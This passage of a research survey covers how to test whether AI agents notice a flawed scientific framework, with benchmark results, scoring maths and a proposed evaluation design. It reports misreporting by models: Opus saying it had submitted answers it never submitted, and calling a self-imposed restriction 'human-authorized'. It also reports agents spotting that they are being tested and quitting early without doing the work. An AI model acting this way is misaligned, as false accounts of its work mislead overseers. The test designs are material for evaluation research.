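|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 62% | 35% | baseline | 3,500 |
| High | 76% | 65% | 2.9 times better | 5,100 |
| Extra high | 97% | 92% | 28 times better | 47,200 |
| Maximum | 93% | 93% | 23 times better | 75,700 |

At the two highest settings, Opus's scores were statistically indistinguishable from Astra's at its default setting, but Opus wrote 14 to 23 times as many tokens. Opus's scores on control tasks also improved, so it had not simply become more suspicious or widened every range.

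Coverage was lower at the maximum setting mainly because some runs reached the experiment's limit on input text and never submitted an answer. In 16 of the 33 runs that failed this way, Opus wrote that it had submitted an answer. When Weston and colleagues doubled the limit for these runs, coverage rose to 99%.

With longer reasoning, Opus mostly learned to choose which of its data to trust, whereas Astra designed experiments whose results the simulator could explain. At the maximum reasoning setting, Opus based its final answer on a single dataset in 99% of runs, up from 39%. It ran a low-power experiment in only 18% of runs, compared with 70% for Astra at the default setting. Opus's approach might fail if none of its data came from suitable conditions.

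Longer reasoning also raised coverage from 56% to 89% for Sonnet 5.5 and from 49% to 90% for Haiku 5.5. The scores of older and open-weight models didn't detectably improve. This was a weak test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer, which wrote only 1.5 and 1.3 times as much at their highest settings, but Gemma 4 wrote about ten times as much and still didn't improve. Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens by default, nearly as many as Opus at its maximum setting, and its ranges contained the truth only 38% of the time. Extra reasoning seems to help only if a model can already recognise the problem and correct for it.

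### Training

Weston and colleagues propose training a model on its own successful high-effort runs, so that it works the same way by default. They suggest that Claude Fable 5.2 already behaves somewhat like this. By default, it reaches 99% coverage but writes about 21,000 tokens per run. At its low setting, it writes 2,800 tokens and coverage falls to 80%, still well above the 62% that Opus reaches with 3,500, so length doesn't fully explain Fable's advantage. The comparison can't show which part of Fable's training is responsible.

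Ma and colleagues measured the effect of training directly in their program for choosing structural edits and experiments. They trained its policy, the part that proposes them, on 2,000 simulated systems with known mechanisms. A search procedure acted as the teacher by trying complete sequences of edits and experiments and ranking the results. The policy first learned to imitate the better sequences, and further training then raised its average return, which is

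$$-\text{prediction error}-\beta\,(\text{model complexity})-\lambda\,(\text{total cost}).$$

The prediction error is measured on new data that the program did not use during discovery. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the size of the two penalties. The total cost includes experiments, proposals and model fitting.

| Version | Exact recovery | Experiments run | Unneeded revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
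| Full method | 89.5% | 18.7 | 1.9% |
| No policy training | 78.8% | 23.0 | 2.5% |
| Uncalibrated predictions | 85.0% | 20.5 | 5.9% |

Training improved recovery by 10.7 percentage points and saved about four experiments per system. Three separate training runs gave recovery rates between 89.0% and 90.25%, so the result does not depend on a lucky run.

### Could training teach needless revision?

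An agent that earns rewards for revising may learn to revise all the time. Suppose the framework is wrong in 90% of its training tasks, and the agent earns one point for revising a wrong framework or keeping an adequate one. It then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the framework is adequate than if it is wrong. The odds that the framework is wrong fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so the agent should still revise. In a laboratory where only 10% of frameworks are wrong, the same evidence leaves a 4% chance that the framework is wrong, so an agent that kept its training habit would revise needlessly 96% of the time when it saw that evidence.

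Training on a realistic share of cases where the framework is adequate reduces this problem. Rewarding the result instead of the revision also helps. Ma and colleagues use a return that has no bonus for changing the model class, and an unnecessary edit lowers the return by adding complexity and cost.

A safeguard outside the trained policy also prevents their program from revising until the class test rejects the current class. Training did not increase the rate of unneeded revisions, which fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, a difference too small to mean much. Weakening the safeguard by removing calibrated predictions had a larger effect: the rate was about three times as high as in the full method, and close to that of the version triggered by large residuals. These results suggest that a policy can be trained without causing more unneeded revisions if a reliable test limits when it can revise, but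 a language model trained to decide for itself when to revise would not have that protection.

### Do the gains carry over?

Ma and colleagues tested their trained program on systems that differed from its training data. The table compares its exact recovery with that of the version that chooses edits and experiments separately.

| Test systems | Chosen separately | Chosen together |
|---|---|---|
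| Familiar combinations of mechanisms | 82.5% | 90.5% |
| New combinations | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| A mechanism absent from training | 68.0% | 79.2% |
| Parameter values outside the training range | 68.0% | 80.5% |
| Different experiment costs | 69.5% | 82.0% |

The full method did worse on unfamiliar systems but kept its lead. The program's library of edits already included the mechanism absent from training, so the program had to learn when to use it but not invent it. The comparison also leaves out the untrained policy, so it shows that the method as a whole transfers but not how much of the 10.7-point gain from training carries over.

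In the DiscoverPhysics worlds, the program succeeded in 42 of 55 trials, compared with 34 for the baseline. Five of the eight additional successes came from one world, but prediction error fell in all 11 worlds. Like the training systems, these worlds are simulations in which the program can repeat experiments freely, so the results are weak evidence about research with slow or irreversible experiments.

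The hint experiment suggests that even transfer within one domain can be difficult. Opus could apply Astra's strategy to conductivity that changes with temperature, but not to heat escaping through the sides of the same kind of plate. Weston and colleagues propose a more demanding test: training open-weight models on the heated-plate tasks, then testing them in a second domain without retraining.

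## How to measure whether an agent notices a wrong framework

A valid test of whether an agent notices a wrong framework has to meet seven requirements, each of which prevents a particular mistake:

| Requirement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| A known truth | Marking a right answer wrong because the answer key is wrong |
| Flaws of graded size | Confusing an agent that misses only faint flaws with one that misses obvious ones |
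| Control tasks | Rewarding an agent that distrusts every framework |
| Experiments the agent designs itself | Giving the agent revealing data that it would never have collected |
| No warning in the prompt | Crediting the agent with a suspicion that the prompt supplied |
| Cases where no offered model is right | Mistaking the ability to pick the best option for the ability to reject them all |
| Separate scores for noticing, naming, correcting and delay | Giving full credit for a diagnosis that the agent then ignores |

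It is hard to ensure that a test's answer key is correct. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to audit 168 benchmarks and found critical problems, including wrong answer keys, in more than a quarter of the tasks. Simulated worlds are more reliable because their designer wrote the laws, but designers can still make mistakes. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) paired familiar laws with altered ones, such as gravity that weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. In one family of worlds, agents kept finding a simple conserved quantity that the designer had not intended, which spoiled the comparison.

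The evaluator also has to confirm that the agent's data can expose the flaw. Chauhan proposes fitting both the familiar class and a wider class that contains the altered law. If the wider class has one extra parameter, the data favour it when

$$N\ln\frac{E_F}{E_T}>\ln N,$$

where $N$ is the number of measurements and $E_F$ and $E_T$ are the mean squared errors of the best familiar and best wider fit. With 100 measurements, the familiar law's error has to be at least 4.7% larger. If it is not, an agent that keeps the familiar law has not ignored any evidence.

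When agents design their own experiments, the test also covers whether they collect data that can expose the flaw. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes investigations in which a narrow peak lay in a gap between the early measurements. Measuring where the candidate models disagreed the most led agents away from that gap. The successful investigations measured inside it early.

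Chauhan's results show why one score is not enough. The agent was a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tested in September 2026. Of 60 planned runs, 20 had produced a readable law:

| | Right mechanism | Wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions passed | 4 | 6 |
| Predictions failed | 3 | 7 |

In one world, the drag on a moving object grew with its speed to the power 1.6. The agent fitted a power of about 1.54 but reported linear drag because it was simpler, and its predictions still passed.

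A test should score whether an agent identifies the fault separately from whether it notices one, because different faults can look alike. *Triage-PiEvo* (2026) points out that a new mechanism and a faulty evaluation can produce equally surprising results. The test should therefore include decoy tasks in which the framework is sound but a sensor or scoring program is broken. An agent that blames the framework in such a task has noticed a real problem but misidentified its cause.

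### Scoring detection and false alarms

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. The framework is wrong in 30 of them and sound in the other 70.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks flagged | 28 of 30 (93%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Sound tasks flagged | 35 of 70 (50%) | 2 of 70 (3%) |
| Detection minus false alarms | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Share of flags that are right | 44% | 91% |

A scores higher on detection alone, but B scores higher once the false-alarm rate is subtracted. With that subtraction, an agent that flags everything, nothing or a random selection scores zero. *InquiTree* (2026) shows that the difference between the two measures matters in practice. Its software sometimes gave agents plausible but false results. As false results became more frequent, agents seemed to become more cautious and asked to redo studies more often. But when many of the same models had to identify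 the false results in a separate test, they did about as well as guessing.

The difference between the rates gives equal weight to the share of wrong frameworks an agent misses and the share of sound frameworks it falsely flags. A finds eight more flaws than B but raises 33 more false alarms, so A is the better choice if a missed flaw is more than about four times as harmful as a false alarm. In a laboratory where only 10% of frameworks are wrong, a missed flaw would have to be more than 16 times as harmful for A to be the better choice, and only 17% of A's flags would be correct, compared with 72% of B's.

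A test also needs enough flawed tasks. To tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 80%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, each agent needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.8\times0.2)}{(0.8-0.6)^2}\approx 78$$

flawed tasks. With 30, the chance of detecting this difference is only about 40%. Even B's lead over A in the table is uncertain: the gap is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.12 if the agents' results are independent.

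Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce the number of flawed tasks needed to compare them. Chauhan plans to use McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks on which two results differ. About 40 flawed tasks are enough if the better agent catches everything the weaker one catches, but more than 80 are needed if their successes are unrelated. Running each task several times makes that task's result more precise, but it cannot replace a wider range of tasks.

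### Corrections by senior researchers

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from real research. For about six months, senior researchers supervised language-model agents on 26 projects, ranging from robotics to cell imaging, and stepped in when the agents' judgement failed. The benchmark turns 248 of these corrections into questions, each a choice between the agent's original plan and a plan reconstructed from the researcher's correction and the later history of the project. The model under test can read the project files as they stood before the correction, and it is marked right if it chooses the corrected plan.

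In one project, an agent was fitting a cloth simulator to recorded motion. It had fixed four of the six parameters at zero in every run, and its ten best fits all lay in the same corner of the search range. The agent proposed a finer search over the other two parameters. The senior researcher objected that there was no evidence for the zeros and asked for a fit of all six. The agent had narrowed its own model class and was tuning within it. Given both plans, Claude Opus 5 chose the finer search regardless of which came first, and described the restriction to two parameters as "human-authorized".

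The table gives the results at medium reasoning effort. Guessing would score 50%.

| | With project files | Plans only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% |
| Researchers new to the projects | 73.4% | not tested |

Every model did worse with the files, although for Astra the difference could be chance. Some of the original agent's explanations in the files are mistaken. In one project, a small language model had scored 0 out of 480 on coding questions, and according to a note, earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault. But the scoring program had skipped the step that extracts the answer, and regrading the same outputs found 70 correct ones. Opus believed the note and chose to test a larger model. The files also show which plan continues the existing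 work, and models may simply favour that plan. Opus gave this as a reason in one response about the cloth.

These percentages do not show how often agents misjudge real research. Sun and colleagues kept mainly cases where five models' responses were divided, then scored the same models on them. They did not use human answers to select the cases, so the models' scores are not directly comparable with people's either. Many cases also test other kinds of judgement, such as how large an experiment should be.

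The more serious gap is the lack of controls. The corrected plan is always the right answer, so an agent could score close to 100% by always rejecting the plan that continued the project. Adding decisions that a senior researcher had reviewed and left unchanged would close this gap.

### Asking an agent whether to stop

*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes a task called dead-end recognition in its suite of 82 short research tasks. The agent reads the logs of five failed attempts to improve a text classifier by changing the learning rate and the dropout rate. The training curves have levelled off. The agent must summarise the runs and recommend whether to continue or whether it is "time to stop and pivot to a different approach".

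This wording gives the agent an idea that it would need to come up with itself in a real project. A neutral request to plan the next experiment would remove the hint. An agent that always recommends stopping would also give the right recommendation, but testing it on a matching set of logs in which accuracy was still rising would reveal that habit.

Wang and colleagues report results by category. The percentages imply that the category containing this task has 13 tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.7 passed ten (76.9%) in each of three scaffolds. The category also includes tasks on other behaviour, such as refusing to falsify a result, so the figure is weak evidence about dead ends. In another task in the suite, which comes closer to testing unprompted detection, the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated data in which the final digits of all the results are identical. Of the combinations of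 model and scaffold tested, only Opus 4.7 in Claude Code noticed.

### Adjusting a theory or extending it

*Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (Olivieri and Hernández, 2026) tests whether a method can tell when a theory needs only an adjustment and when it must be extended with a new concept. The test uses 30 "transition cards", each containing a familiar law, three to five candidate laws, and data from the conditions where the familiar law works, from new conditions, and from the overlap between them. Half the cards need only an adjustment, such as a correction to the pendulum formula for wide swings. The other half need an extension, such as Einstein's rule for adding velocities close to the speed of light.

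The method fits each candidate separately to the familiar and the new conditions, then compares the two fits in the overlap. This is the same idea as fitting O'Hagan's machine separately at low and high effort. The candidate with the lowest total wins:

$$R_s+R_o+1.5R_t+1.5G+2C+1.5P+0.25K.$$

$R_s$, $R_o$ and $R_t$ are the misfits in the familiar, overlapping and new conditions, and $G$ is the disagreement between the two fits in the overlap. $C$ penalises broken constraints, $P$ penalises a law that does not reduce to the old one where the old one works, and $K$ is a penalty that Olivieri and Hernández assigned to each change. On one velocity card, the unchanged law scores 3.870, a polynomial correction 0.771 and Einstein's rule 0.401.

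The method gave the intended law on 27 of 30 cards and the right type of change on all 30. Using only the misfit in the new conditions also gave the intended law on 27 cards, but the right type of change on only 27. Checking agreement in the overlap therefore helped to separate adjustment from extension, though the set of problems was small and fairly easy.

The experiment tests a scoring rule without a language model, and the right law is always among the candidates. To test agents with the cards, an evaluator would have to remove the candidates and alter the laws, since any current model knows relativity. The cards that need only an adjustment help detect needless extension, but the set also needs cards on which the old law works unchanged.

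### How existing tests compare

| Test | Known truth | Graded flaws | Controls | Own experiments | No warning | All options can be wrong | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciResearch-Eval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 3 tasks | Naming, correcting |
| DiscoverPhysics | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | None offered | Prediction, explanation |
| Chauhan's paired worlds | Mostly | No | Yes, but few run | No | Yes | None offered | Prediction, mechanism |
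| Zhang and Li's edited data | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Noticing, following the data |
| Sun and colleagues' corrections | Expert judgement | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues' dead-end task | Expert judgement | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Olivieri and Hernández's cards | Yes | No | Partly | No | Does not apply | No | Law, type of change |
| Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations | Expert judgement | No | No | Yes | Yes | None offered | No |

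SciResearch-Eval, the heated-plate benchmark, comes closest to measuring whether an agent notices a wrong framework, but it covers only one kind of experiment. None of these tests measures how long the agent takes to notice. TraceML and TasteVal are not in the table because they measure how agents work on ordinary projects with no planted flaw.

### What can make a good score misleading

An agent can already know the answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that it followed the evidence. Zhang and Li's Claude agents were 95% accurate but met all three conditions for following the evidence in only 41% of runs. Few existing questions allow this check. Zhang and Li started with 193 and found 22 that could be answered from the supplied data, and for four of those the data did not support the official answer. Changing the laws and replacing names with codes makes it less likely that an agent already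 knows the answer.

An agent may also work out that it is in a test. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents discovered that they had swapped some data because a compressed file still had a revealing name. They then passed every file, including the originals, through the same program. Weston and colleagues gave their tasks meaningless identifiers and the same neutral description, and scanned the files for clues. Neither precaution helps if an agent assumes that tests contain traps. Control tasks, where the framework is sound, can expose that assumption, particularly when they are as common in the test as sound frameworks are in ordinary work. In SciResearch-Eval, about 70% of tasks have something wrong with them, so an agent that suspected every task would usually be right.

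Language-model judges can reward the wrong behaviour. Zhang and Li gave judges the original answer key and records of runs on reversed data. A run that followed the reversed data outscored one that ignored it only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, and 10% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges to grade whether the answer followed the data raised both figures above 70%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists two other weaknesses: judges miss the same errors as each other, and they favour an option because of its position. Weston and colleagues counted a diagnosis only when judges from two developers agreed, which helps less if both judges miss the same errors.

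An agent can also easily mislead a checker when the agent decides what the checker sees. The note about the scoring program misled Opus even though the same files contained the code that disproved it. Lee and colleagues describe agents that kept relying on their own checking program in later reviews without confirming that it covered the original plan, so required experiments remained missing. An evaluator should therefore take data and residuals from the software's log of every action, and choose which fits to rerun itself.

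Finally, results change with reasoning effort, and more effort sometimes makes them worse. On Sun and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 36.1% at low effort to 29.2% at maximum. When all five models reconsidered their answers, the first review corrected 422 choices but made 302 correct ones wrong, and the second corrected 264 but made 305 wrong. In Weston and colleagues' experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort hit the limit on input text in 60 of 66 runs and scored worse than at its default setting. Cost can also change which model to recommend. Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort had nearly the same coverage as GPT-6 Astra at its default setting, for $0.09 a run instead of $1.04.

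### A specification

An evaluation that meets these requirements could have two tracks. The first would contain 300 simulated tasks across three subjects, such as heat flow, motion and chemical reactions.

| Hidden situation | Tasks | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Framework wrong, misfit 2 to 5 times the noise | 30 | Reject the framework |
| Framework wrong, misfit 5 to 15 times the noise | 30 | Reject the framework |
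| Framework wrong, misfit over 15 times the noise | 30 | Reject the framework |
| Framework sound, but a faulty sensor, coarse numerics or weak data | 60 | Name that problem and keep the framework |
| Nothing wrong | 150 | Keep the framework |

The size of the misfit is measured in the most revealing experiment the agent is allowed to run, so the starting data can look fine. In a third of the flawed tasks, the agent receives several simulators, all of them wrong. An equal number of sound tasks offer a similar choice that includes the right simulator. The 90 flawed tasks are enough to distinguish a 60% detection rate from an 80% one, but the 30 tasks at each misfit size are not.

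Each run would work as follows:

1. A neutral prompt asks the agent to measure a physical quantity, predict the result of a new experiment and write its conclusions. It says nothing about whether the simulator is adequate.
2. The agent designs up to eight experiments while the software logs every action.
3. Afterwards, the evaluator applies Ma and colleagues' class test to the agent's data in the order they arrived, using the true law for the test's predictions. In a flawed task, delay is the number of experiments between the point where this test rejects the framework and the point where the agent first does.
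4. If the test never rejects a wrong framework, the evaluator records a poor choice of experiments instead of a failure to notice.

The noticing score is detection minus false alarms. The naming score is the share of flawed and decoy tasks in which the agent identifies the actual problem. Two language models from different developers grade the naming, and people check a sample. The correcting score is the interval score for the measured quantity. Logging the agent's stated probabilities, as in Takahara and Mizoguchi's protocol, would show more precisely when the agent changes its mind. But asking for a probability after every experiment also warns the agent that something may be wrong, so this should be done in a separate set of runs.

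Every agent should attempt each task three times at its default setting and at least once at a higher one. Runs that never submit an answer count as failures, and the evaluator repeats them with twice the budget to see whether the budget limit caused the failure. At the prices Weston and colleagues paid, the 900 default runs would cost about $940 for Astra and $1,400 for Fable 5.2.

The long track would use 20 questions from unpublished studies, and the researchers who did those studies would grade the answers, as in the shadow evaluations. Blind peer review is a poor substitute. Kirgis and colleagues note that two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers they both judged, and that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

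Each of the twenty projects would begin with an approach already under way and a record of earlier work. In ten projects, the researchers know that the approach fails, while in the other ten it failed its early tests but eventually worked. The agent would have six days and $3,000 of model use. At any point it could continue, stop and report, or restart by giving a fresh copy of itself the question and data but not the notes.

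Before the run, the researchers write down what evidence would justify giving up. Stopping or restarting earns credit only if the approach really fails and the agent has produced such evidence. Otherwise, an agent could earn credit by quitting at once. Fei and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3.7-Max wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and ended after about 65 seconds without running any code. Abandoning one of the ten sound approaches counts as a false alarm. Du and Chung name the same two errors in their instructions to their agents, "hopping between research directions recklessly" and staying "deadlocked into a single method class".

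The long track would cost up to $60,000 per agent in model use, and ten failing approaches are far too few to rank agents of similar ability. The long track could still show whether agents that do well in the simulated track also give up failing approaches in real research.
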